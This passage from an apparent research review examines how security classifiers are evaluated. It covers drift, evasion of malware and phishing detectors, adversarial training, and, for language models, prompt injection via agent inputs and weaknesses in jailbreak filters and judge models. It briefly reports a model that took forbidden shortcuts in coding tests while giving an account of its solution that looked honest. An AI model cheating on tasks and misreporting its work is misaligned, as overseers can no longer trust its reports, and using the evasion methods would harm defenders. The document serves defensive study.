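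| Detector | What it reads | Ordinary test | Later files | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | Features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | Raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | Raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | The file drawn as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The ordinary test scores of these models differ by 0.02 and their attack scores by 0.79, so the ordinary test is almost useless for predicting which of them would resist an attacker. The later score isn't a reliable predictor either. NGramConv had the second-best later score of all 30 detectors but failed almost completely under attack.

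Age may not explain the whole drop on later files, because those files came from a different collection. Their dates come from timestamps that malware authors can fake, although Ponte and colleagues removed implausible ones. The attacks also used only malware from the original collection. A real attacker can write new malware and then alter it, which none of the three scores covers.

A robustness score, which measures how well a model resists small changes to known attacks, can depend on how the data were split. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors, and a neural network's score fell from 0.909 with a random split to 0.803 with a time-ordered one. XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, scored at least 0.98 with either split. But when a type of attack was left out of its training data, XGBoost detected only 40% of that type on average.

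### A phishing detector in Poland

*BadDomains* (Seweryn, Białczak and Chytry-Trzeciak, 2026) describes a detector that passed a careful time-ordered test and then did far worse in use. It was built at NASK, which runs the .pl domain registry, and CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident response team. Every two hours, the detector scores newly registered .pl domains for the risk that criminals will use them for phishing. It uses the domain name, the owner's contact details and the history of the company that registered the domain, and checks the name against a list of brands and words that current campaigns use. The system retrains every day using labels from CERT Polska's public Warning List of phishing domains.

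The test covered September 2023 to March 2024 and met all three *TESSERACT* conditions. For each day, the researchers trained a model on older registrations and tested it on that day's. They left a five-day gap because most phishing domains reach the list within that time. They also kept the natural share of phishing, which was 3,950 of 460,636 registrations, or 0.85%.

Deployment began on 29 November 2024. In the first 132 days, only 377 of 248,318 registrations were phishing, or 0.15%. The researchers also ran Premadoma, an older system for .eu domains that they had adapted, for comparison:

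| System and period | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDomains, evaluation | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| BadDomains, early deployment | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Premadoma, evaluation | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Premadoma, early deployment | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

BadDomains found far more phishing than Premadoma in the evaluation. In deployment, it found only half as much but raised many fewer false alarms.

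Seweryn and colleagues attribute the decline to data drift, mainly the fall in phishing's share of registrations. Criminals had moved elsewhere, and .pl domains fell from 14.37% to 3.22% of Warning List entries, while the list as a whole grew slightly faster than before. Those who stayed used subdomains more, and entries without one fell from 50.51% to 28.11% of the .pl total. The researchers suggest that the list itself, and close cooperation with the registry, may have made .pl more expensive for criminals, though they say they can't be sure. If so, the defence was partly working while the detector's score fell sharply.

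### What the lower base rate explains

As with the malware filter in the first section, a lower base rate cuts precision. In the evaluation, BadDomains caught about 3,280 phishing domains and raised about 1,150 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.25%. With the same recall and false positive rate, early deployment would have produced about 313 correct alarms and 625 false ones:

$$P = \frac{313}{313 + 625} \approx 0.33, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.33 \times 0.83}{0.33 + 0.83} \approx 0.48$$

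The base rate alone could have cut F1 from 0.79 to about 0.48. It explains the whole drop in precision, since actual precision was 0.38, slightly higher than the base rate alone would predict.

The lower base rate doesn't by itself explain the drop in recall. Recall is measured only on phishing domains, so having fewer of them makes it noisier but doesn't push it down. Pendlebury and colleagues showed this for Android malware by varying its share of the test set, which changed precision but left recall constant. The drop in recall would have been enough on its own to ruin the score. With recall at 0.11 and everything else, including the base rate, as in the evaluation, F1 would have been about 0.16.

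There is an indirect route from the base rate to recall, because BadDomains kept retraining on data with less phishing in it. Suppose its scores behave like probabilities, and a domain would have scored 0.7 in the evaluation. If phishing becomes between five and six times rarer in the training data, the same evidence gives a score of about 0.29. The threshold was fixed at 0.5, so the domain now passes. Pendlebury and colleagues saw the same pattern, with lower recall and higher precision when the training data contained less malware. BadDomains did become much more cautious. It flagged roughly one domain in 100 during the evaluation and one in 2,300 in early deployment. (The training data also included older phishing domains, which would have weakened this effect.)

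The researchers then tried a moving threshold. Each day, the system works out what share of the last seven days' domains are known phishing, and lowers the threshold until it would have flagged that share. Between April and July 2025 they ran both versions on the same 195,570 registrations, of which 242 were phishing:

| BadDomains version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
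| Moving threshold | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The new threshold doubled recall, so the old one caused some of the missed detections. It also roughly tripled the false alarms, from about 31 to 94. The paper reports this increase as 23%, which is actually the relative difference between the two precision figures.

Recall was still far below 0.83, most likely because the phishing domains had changed. The registry sees only the registered domain, not its subdomains. A criminal who used to register a name containing a bank's brand can instead register a bland name and add the brand as a subdomain later, where BadDomains can't detect it. Premadoma's results support this explanation. Its training procedure repeated phishing examples until they made up a set share of the data, so phishing becoming rarer should have affected its scores less, yet its recall fell by more than half.

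The published figures can't show how much of the loss was due to each cause, because recall was measured at different false positive rates. It was 0.83 at a rate of 0.25% and 0.24 at a rate of 0.05%. An even lower threshold would have caught more phishing, but nobody has reported how much more. Comparing recall at the same false positive rate in both periods would show how much each cause contributed.

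### A detector that influences its own labels

Once BadDomains was running, analysts reviewed the domains it flagged and added confirmed phishing to the Warning List. That list supplied the system's training labels and test answers, so its own detections affected both. A phishing domain that BadDomains flags is more likely to reach the list and count as a success, while one that everybody misses is never listed and so doesn't count as a failure.

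Seweryn and colleagues acknowledge that the deployment results aren't a fully independent estimate. The part of the bias that can be calculated is small. Of the 59 phishing domains that the moving-threshold version found, only 8 came from no other source. Without those 8, recall would be 51 out of 234, or 0.22 instead of 0.24. Nobody can calculate the effect of phishing domains that every source missed.

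The list can also make the detector look worse than it is. Analysts add a domain only after seeing a phishing page, and some criminals hide their pages from analysts. Of the 94 apparent false alarms, 16 showed signs of phishing. If all 16 were phishing, F1 would rise from 0.30 to about 0.36, an increase of 22%. The paper reports the increase as 22 percentage points, which would overstate the improvement more than threefold.

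The researchers also changed the labels between the two deployment periods, adding 131 domains from campaigns that used subdomains. Comparing thresholds on the same registrations is therefore more reliable than comparing the periods.

### Evasions of deployed products

In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber reported that it could get malware past Cylance's antivirus product by adding text from a popular video game to the file. According to SC Media, Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Skylight's post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says the method worked on all the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests, and says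 an attacker would need little effort in either case.

Harmless content could outweigh malicious content in the same file, and the evaluation had not caught this. A test that added material from trusted programs to known malware would probably have exposed the weakness, which spammers had already exploited in spam filters by adding "good" words to their messages. Cylance released a fix within three days that removed the most easily manipulated features and added checks for tampering, but the CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features.

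According to the public vulnerability record CVE-2019-20634, Proofpoint's email filter, in versions up to September 2019, put its scores in email headers. An outsider could collect these scores, train a copy of the model and use the copy to write malicious emails that scored better. A test whose threat model assumes the attacker learns only whether an email arrived would underestimate an attacker who can read the score.

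In *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems*, Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues studied systems that rate internet domains by the records that connect names to servers. Working with a security vendor, they evaded its commercial system 100% of the time, for less than $10 a campaign and with two weeks of effort. Earlier researchers had argued that evasion would be too expensive for most criminals, but had not measured the cost. Many of these systems' features describe a domain's surroundings, such as its popularity or the other domains on the same server, and an attacker can imitate those of a legitimate site. Imitation was simpler than the standard methods of adversarial machine learning, which were impractical because an attacker can't easily turn a desired set of feature values into real domain records.

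Gmail uses Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, to help decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind changed 13 bytes per file and made Magika misidentify the type 90% of the time, so the wrong scanner could receive the malware. They had Gmail's permission and sent the files only to themselves.

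Magika's developers had tested its accuracy and warned that they hadn't designed it to resist attacks. Gmail added it because it identified many file types better than older tools, so the combined system depended on a part that nobody had tested as a security measure. The 90% figure is for evading Magika alone. The team also showed in a proof of concept that malware could get through the whole pipeline, but gave no measured success rate. Google has since deployed a hardened version, against which a well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

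### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to build a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors. It argues that outsiders don't have the model's weights, that the system isn't built for them to query, and that they can't change each feature independently. It concludes that simple changes requiring no knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers, so resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

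Evidence about attackers' habits mostly supports this. The makers of the phishing pages in the first section cropped and blurred images. Malware authors can also evade detection with patience and no mathematics. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that they often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner detects them.

One explanation is that attackers use easy methods because those methods work. Galloway and colleagues found gradient-style attacks impractical but still evaded a leading product every time, so a system isn't necessarily safe just because gradient attacks on it are impractical. If defenders block the easy methods, harder ones become more attractive. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues agree that very few attackers have used gradients, and they say this is usually because something else is easier. They offer Magika as an exception,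 although the people who attacked it were researchers. Google had published Magika's weights, so computing a small change was easier than disguising malware well enough to deceive a specialised scanner.

The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that few have occurred. Analysts can rarely tell from an evasive file how its maker found the alteration, and nobody records the files that evade every product. Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about what most attackers do today, but that doesn't mean an operator can skip gradient tests, particularly if the model's weights are public or outsiders can use its scores to build a good copy.

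### Choosing tests

An evaluator with limited time should start with the easiest changes that keep the input working, and test them on the whole product at the threshold it will use. If pasted text is enough to get malware through, a precise measurement with projected gradient descent adds little to the decision. If the easy changes fail, a gradient attack shows how much more a skilled attacker could do. Galloway and colleagues' measure, the money and time an attack takes, is more useful to an operator than a distance between feature vectors.

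Accuracy tests should be run in time order and report recall at a fixed false positive rate for each month, so that readers can recalculate precision for a different base rate. The EMBER2024 classifier from the first section detects 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. On a test set that is half malware, 99% of its alarms are correct. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) suggests also checking a ratio of about one malicious file to 55 harmless ones, which other researchers describe as close to what companies see on their computers. At that ratio, only 63% of the alarms would be correct. The same calculation would have shown the Polish team that BadDomains' F1 could fall to 0.48 if phishing became rarer.

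False positive rates take time to measure because a harmless site stays on a blocklist until somebody complains. In *Indicator of Benignity*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 120,000 false alarms that customers of a large security vendor reported over six years. Half of the reports arrived more than 120 days after the detection, so they recommend running a detector in production for more than four months before judging its false positive rate.

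A time-ordered test covers only changes that had already happened when the data were collected. The BadDomains evaluation ended in March 2024, so no split of its data could have shown how phishers would use .pl domains a year later. The evaluators could have simulated one such change by moving brand names from the registered domains into subdomains, and then measured how many of those domains the model still caught.

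## Does retraining on new data close the gaps?

Retraining on new data recovers much of the accuracy a model loses to drift, but it does little against evasion unless the new data include evasive inputs. Even then, it mostly protects against attacks like those that produced the inputs. Frequent retraining isn't enough either, since BadDomains retrained every day and still missed most phishing domains once deployed. The usual remedies are active learning for drift and adversarial training for evasion.

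### Active learning and adversarial training

In active learning, the operator regularly picks a small number of new inputs, asks experts to label them, and updates the model with the results. Saul and colleagues call it the predominant technique against drift in malware detection, but say the expert labelling makes it costly and slow. Many systems choose the inputs the model is least certain about. If a filter gives three files a 97%, 52% and 4% chance of being malicious, analysts label the second and don't check the third, even if it is well-disguised malware.

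Operators can retrain on a schedule or wait for a drift alarm. Berruz Chungata and colleagues found that waiting for an alarm lowered accuracy only slightly and avoided a lot of retraining. They measured accuracy as malware families changed, not under an evasion attack. If operators wait for an alarm, an attack too small to set it off won't trigger retraining.

New labels also can't help with features that the model doesn't read. Most Android malware detectors look for a fixed list of features that their developers choose before deployment. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) found in *More Is Never Less* that a standard list of 10,000 features covered only 27% of a typical app's features during their test period. Given the same monthly labelling, one of their own detectors scored an F1 of 42.9 out of 100 with the fixed list and 48.1 when it could read every feature.

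Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. In the notation of the earlier sections, it tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the training data and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The inner part is an attack. For each input $x$, it searches the allowed versions $A(x)$ for the one with the highest loss $L$, meaning the one that the model gets most wrong. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on those worst cases. Developers can rarely compute the inner maximum exactly, so they use an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), and the model learns to resist what that attack finds.

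Retraining can reduce accuracy. The linear filter from the section on searching could learn to catch the altered file by adding 0.1 to every score, but that has the same effect as lowering its threshold and would cause more false alarms.

### An attack that sees only verdicts

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested both repairs on Android malware detectors. They first attacked detectors that had neither repair. Their attack, also called REPLICANT, adds pieces of code from harmless apps to malware while leaving the malicious functions intact. An attacking program learns by trial and error which pieces to add and when to submit the app to the detector. It earns 100 points for an evasion and loses one point for each added piece and each failed submission.

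The program practises on a substitute detector that the attacker trained on different data. The real target returns only "malicious" or "harmless", and the program can submit each app at most 20 times. McFadden and colleagues tried 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, covering seven kinds of detector, three feature spaces and two training years. The attack succeeded on 78.8% of the malware on average. When the substitute and the target had the same design, features and training year, it succeeded on 96.6%, after an average of 3.6 submissions.

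Adding pieces of code and submitting apps at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, so these detectors were weak even against an attacker with no strategy. The researchers calculated how each piece of code would change an app's features instead of rebuilding and running every app, so the result is slightly less direct than a test on finished apps.

These rates cover only malware that every detector caught before the attack. Even without an attack, models trained on apps from 2021 missed 64% of 2022 malware and 95% of 2024 malware, so attackers had little to gain by 2024.

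### Three years of updates

McFadden and colleagues then hardened the detectors over 15 rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained a new attacking program with full access to the current model's scores. They added every evasive app it produced, including those from early in its training, to the model's training data.

After the last round, REPLICANT succeeded 9.9% of the time with full access to the model. The older code-insertion method of Pierazzi and colleagues, which the models hadn't trained on, succeeded 16.3% of the time. When the researchers hardened the models with the older method instead, that method still succeeded 35.6% of the time and REPLICANT succeeded 62.4% of the time. The older method always adds whichever piece lowers the score most, so it tends to reuse the same few pieces and gives the model less variety to learn from. Hardening with REPLICANT lowered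 the average F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

The central comparison follows the detectors from 2022 to 2024. Those with active learning received 400 new labels a month, chosen by uncertainty. Performance is the area under time for F1, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Repair | Performance over time | Evaded, attacker with full access | Evaded, attacker sees only verdicts |
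|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Combined method | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled performance but hardly reduced evasion. Adversarial training stopped almost all the evasion, but the models remained nearly as outdated as before.

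Active learning restored the hardened models' performance, but the evasion rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. The monthly updates contained no evasive apps, so the models probably lost some of their resistance as they adjusted to the new data.

The combined method, which McFadden and colleagues call robust active learning, adds a round of adversarial training to every monthly update. It trains a new attacking program on that month's malware, then trains the model on the evasive versions this program produces, along with the 400 newly labelled apps. The method performed about as well as ordinary active learning and had an evasion rate of 0.6%.

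That 0.6% is probably too optimistic. In the three-year test, the attacking programs never changed, even as the detectors were updated. Against them, even the models with only adversarial training had an evasion rate of 0.1%, compared with 9.9% in the earlier test with full access. An attacker who retrained every month, as the defender did, would probably do better. The comparison is still good evidence that active learning can undo hardening, because an unchanged attacking program became much more successful.

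### Additions the model hasn't seen

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the changes in $A(x)$, which the defender has to guess. McFadden and colleagues tested a wrong guess by hardening detectors with only half of their pieces of code. When the attacker had the same half, the attack succeeded 8.7% of the time. They then added the other pieces in steps, and an attacker with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. Against detectors hardened with the full set, the same attack succeeded only 9.9% of the time.

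The new pieces came from the same collection, and the attacker used the same technique of adding only harmless code. Suppose calendar code and photo-editing code both make an app look harmless to the model. If the training attacks add only calendar code, the model can learn to ignore calendar code but still treat photo-editing code as a sign that an app is harmless. The training loss doesn't penalise this until an attack exploits it.

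Herzog and colleagues avoid this problem by designing MalSets, a detector whose malware score never falls when an attacker adds code to an app. In an ordinary detector, harmless features can offset suspicious ones. If secretly sending text messages adds 3 points to an app's score and each of four harmless features subtracts 1, the total is −1 and the app passes. MalSets computes 200 internal measures for each feature and keeps only the highest value of each measure. Adding a feature can't lower any of these values, and the final score never falls when they rise.

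None of the five attacks tested evaded MalSets, and its guarantee also covers additions to an app that nobody has thought of yet. But MalSets can't count harmless features as evidence that an app is safe, and its F1 score was 38.4, compared with 48.1 for a similar design without this restriction. It also offers no guarantee against an attacker who removes or disguises malicious features.

### Two attacks on a Windows detector

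Li and colleagues found a similar limit with AdvDA, the drift-adaptive Windows detector from the first section. AdvDA draws each file as an image and updates every month with 500 newly labelled files. One of their attacks uses PGD to change pixel values directly. The other, MalGuise, rewrites the program itself by sending some of its function calls on a detour through added code that has no effect. The table gives averages over five monthly updates in 2024. "Small" PGD changes are up to 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and "larger" ones are up to 8:

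| Extra training | Evaded by small PGD changes | Evaded by larger PGD changes | Evaded by MalGuise | Malware detected, no attack | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small PGD changes | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, newer malware only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, older and newer malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

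Neither kind of training protected against the other attack. After training on small PGD changes, a stronger version of the same attack still succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training on the larger PGD changes reduced that rate to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of ordinary malware.

Including older malware in the MalGuise training, shown in the last row, was not worthwhile. It lowered evasion by about two points, which is less than the month-to-month variation, and cut ordinary detection by more than half. Each update also took about 77 times as long as with no defence, with nearly all of that time spent attacking the older files. Li and colleagues think MalGuise's changes are too specific to individual programs for the model to learn much about new files from altered old ones.

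The evasion rates are rough because some come from few files. To test every model on the same files, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine models detected, which left 54 files in one month at the strictest threshold. These were also the easiest files to detect, so the rates may be higher for malware closer to the threshold. The 12.9% rate for the undefended model is also specific to this detector. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time when Li and colleagues ran it against MalConv, which reads raw bytes.

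They suggest running a PGD-trained model and a MalGuise-trained model together and flagging any file that either one detects. An attacker would then have to evade both with the same file. They haven't tested this combination, and it could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 2% if each model has a rate of 1%.

### Repeated patching in Go

In an earlier case, repeated patching left new weaknesses in programs that play the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacking program that lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. It led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe and then lost. One of the researchers learned the technique and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

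In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions like these. The patched program stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) then trained the attacker further against the December 2023 version, and it won 65% of games. They also found a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, but by May 2024 another ring attack was winning 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.

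Tseng and colleagues also ran their own nine rounds of attack and repair. The final program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the newest attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 search steps. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096, so the repairs made some attacks harder. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer didn't remove the weakness either, as a retrained attacker won 78% of games against the transformer.

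Most of the successful attacks on the Go programs were variations on the ring, which a person can learn to recognise from a short explanation. The programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. This happened even though Go should be an easy case, since the rules limit what an attacker can do and the programs already play far better than people.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They also cite work from the same period on a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, which was more robust but still vulnerable to some ring positions. Later in 2024, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer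 in Board Games* tested mixed networks against the ring attacker. KataGo's first patch also stopped an existing attacker, so a stronger test would be to train a new one against the mixed network.

### When attackers supply the training data

If an attack reaches a filter that keeps learning, analysts may label some of the attacker's files and the model can learn from them. Herzog and colleagues tested this by altering every malicious app from January 2022 onwards and letting the altered apps compete for the 400 monthly labels. The attacker had full access to each model and could add up to 100 pieces of code per app. In a second version, the attacker kept changing each app until the model was also confident enough in its "harmless" verdict that analysts were unlikely to label the app. TIF, HCC, DeepDrebin and DRMD are neural networks from earlier research:

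| Detector | F1, no attack | Evaded, no altered apps in retraining | Evaded, altered apps in retraining | F1, altered apps in retraining | Evaded, attacker also avoids labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 30.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 100% |
| TIF | 39.6 | 100% | 96.7% | 1.9 | 99.4% |
| HCC | 38.1 | 100% | 82.9% | 7.2 | 90.9% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% | 55.4% | 17.4 | 49.5% |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 100% | 26.0% | 32.3 | 20.7% |
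| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.4 | 0% |

Active learning can therefore partly replace adversarial training if it receives evasive examples, but the benefit depends heavily on the detector. DRMD recovered most of its performance, while DREBIN learned nothing useful. Avoiding the analysts helped the attacker against HCC and TIF but not against DeepDrebin or DRMD. The test may also overstate the benefit of active learning, because the attacker altered all the malware, which made up about a tenth of all apps. A rarer attack would leave far fewer examples for analysts to label.

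An attacker can use the same route to teach the model something false. Choosing inputs by uncertainty can greatly increase one person's influence. About 4,700 apps arrive each month in this dataset. An attacker who submits 100 harmless apps that score close to the decision threshold would supply about 2% of a month's apps but could take up a quarter of that month's 400 labels.

Correct labels don't remove this risk. Attackers could upload harmless apps that contain features typical of malware, and a model that trains on enough of them may give those features less weight. Malware with the same features could then evade the model unaltered. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that MalSets isn't immune to poisoning either.

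## How do testing and monitoring change for language models and agents?

A malware filter returns one of two verdicts, which anyone who knows what the file does can check. A language model takes and produces free text, and when it works as an agent it also reads documents and operates tools. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that security problems have become less clearly defined and harder to measure as a result, while the field still hadn't solved the simpler problem of models being fooled by small changes to images.

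### No fixed limits and no simple count

Evaluators of image classifiers usually agree on a limit to how much an attack may change an image, such as 8/255 per colour value. The shared limit lets researchers compare defences, although resisting such small changes doesn't make a model secure. Language models have no equivalent, because any text could be an attack. In the notation of the first section, the set of allowed alterations $A(x)$ has no boundary and no longer depends on an original input $x$. Two evaluators who report attack success rates of 5% and 40% may have searched different sets of texts.

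Someone also has to judge whether an attack succeeded. A tester can check whether an altered malware file still runs and passes the filter, but whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Some apparent successes reveal no weakness, such as when a model repeats harmful text that the user supplied.

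The answers to the same prompt also vary, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. A prompt that produces a failure 5% of the time will pass a single trial 95% of the time, so one clean answer is weak evidence even about that exact prompt.

Agents give attackers more ways in, because any email, web page, shared document or tool result that an agent reads can contain a prompt injection. An evaluator has to test each of these channels with the tools connected, since the same injected sentence might have no effect in one setup and make the agent forward a password in another. Part of the scoring is easier with agents, because the evaluator can check the log of tool calls to see whether the agent sent the password.

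Some researchers think jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than attacks on image classifiers. The developer only has to prevent one kind of behaviour in every context, while an image classifier has to give the right answer in each. This argument is persuasive when the developer can define the behaviour exactly, as with the secret strings blocked by Deep and colleagues' output filter, but less persuasive for harmful advice. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science choose narrow problems with formal definitions.

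### Prompt and output filters on unfamiliar attacks

Many operators put a prompt filter in front of the model, an output filter behind it, or both. Like the malware filter, these are classifiers with thresholds, false alarms and blind spots. When a prompt filter misses 10% of attacks and an output filter misses 10% of the harmful answers, the pair will miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss the same cases. An evaluator has to run the same attacks through both filters to measure how much their errors overlap. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, including four separate filters, and adaptive attacks got past all four filters. Filters can also fail on attacks that nobody adapted to them.

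Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this by withholding whole datasets from training. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. His filters were simple classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The usual test mixes all the datasets and holds back a random fifth of the prompts at a time. On that test, a filter based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.996, meaning a 99.6% chance of scoring a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. When he withheld one dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

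The filters had partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so in those the source determines the label. Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. The Android collections had a similar problem, because their harmless apps were newer than their malicious ones. Adversarial training and several standard methods for reducing reliance on such shortcuts didn't close the gap.

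Pooling might account for some of the drop in AUC, because the withheld scores came from separately trained classifiers whose scales may differ. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, where knowing a prompt's source isn't enough to classify it. Accuracy depended heavily on which position in the prompt the classifier read. On one withheld dataset, it was 71% with one position and 29% with the other, and the position that did worse there did better on another dataset.

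A random split can be even more misleading when prompts come from templates. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a fine-tuned filter scored 100% on a random tenth of the data, but about 70% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When three attack types were withheld from training, accuracy fell to 75.5% (±3.3 points). Some attacks in this second test belonged to types the filter had trained on, so accuracy on the new types alone may have been lower.

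Munirathinam tested the rule-based part of his detector on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks that he hadn't used to design it. It caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in the respective benchmarks. It found about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle attacks that were hidden in documents and lacked such wording. His writing-style detector had a perfect F1 score on synthetic data made for the project, but scored zero on 50 newly generated business documents, 30 of which contained an attack. Several detectors together found 22 of the 30, and their published F1 score of 0.815 implies that they also flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents.

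| Filter | Test that resembles the training or design data | Test on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Fomin, classifier on activations | AUC 0.996 | AUC 0.912, one dataset withheld at a time |
| *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* | 100% accuracy | 75.5% accuracy, three attack types withheld |
| Munirathinam, style detector alone | F1 1.000 | F1 0.000, new business documents |

The three rows use different measures, so they don't show which filter is best.

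Unfamiliar formats can also cause false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests filters on prompts wrapped in the format of a tool's output or surrounded by other text, as they would be in a retrieved document. This mainly makes the filters flag more harmless prompts, because they learned in training to associate certain formats with attacks. This is a serious problem for agents, which read a lot of such text. If an agent reads 50 pages and tool results per task, a filter with a 1% false positive rate will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of tasks. At a 0.1% rate, the share falls to about 5%.

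A large attack collection may also contain fewer distinct tests than its size suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack and on real users' conversations. It found that the prompts in one family all made the same underlying request, so a detector could score well just by recognising the topic. The study replaced that family with one containing 850 different requests.

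### Judge models and their errors

Evaluators with thousands of answers to score usually use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with this. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can also fool both the model and the judge, so that a successful attack isn't counted. Finally, a defence whose filter resembles the judge gets a nearly perfect score whatever else it lets through, which is the same problem as with Deep and colleagues' filter and scorer.

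Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low success rate. Suppose it recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 attacks, 10 really succeed. The judge will flag 9 of those and about 20 of the others, so the evaluator will report a success rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. The formula that estimated the share of malware from a filter's verdicts also works here:

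$$\frac{0.0288 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.01$$

As with malware, the correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates. A defence that changes the style of the model's answers may also change those rates, so an evaluator should measure them separately for each defence.

To measure the judge's errors, people have to check random samples of both the answers it labeled harmful and the answers it labeled harmless. If they check 300 answers labeled harmless and find no mistakes, up to 1% of such answers could still be harmful. Among 10,000 such answers, that would be up to 100 successful attacks that the judge missed.

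Human reviewers can also be wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 takes forbidden shortcuts in programming tasks. An automated grader correctly marked some runs as cheating, but on a quick read these verdicts looked like errors because the model's account of its solution seemed honest. The numbers in that account differed slightly from those in the code. A reviewer who had read only the model's explanations would have overruled the grader.

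### Easy questions with no attacker

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, in which the task is the same but the names, order or layout differ. Each model answered each question six times. The paper used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

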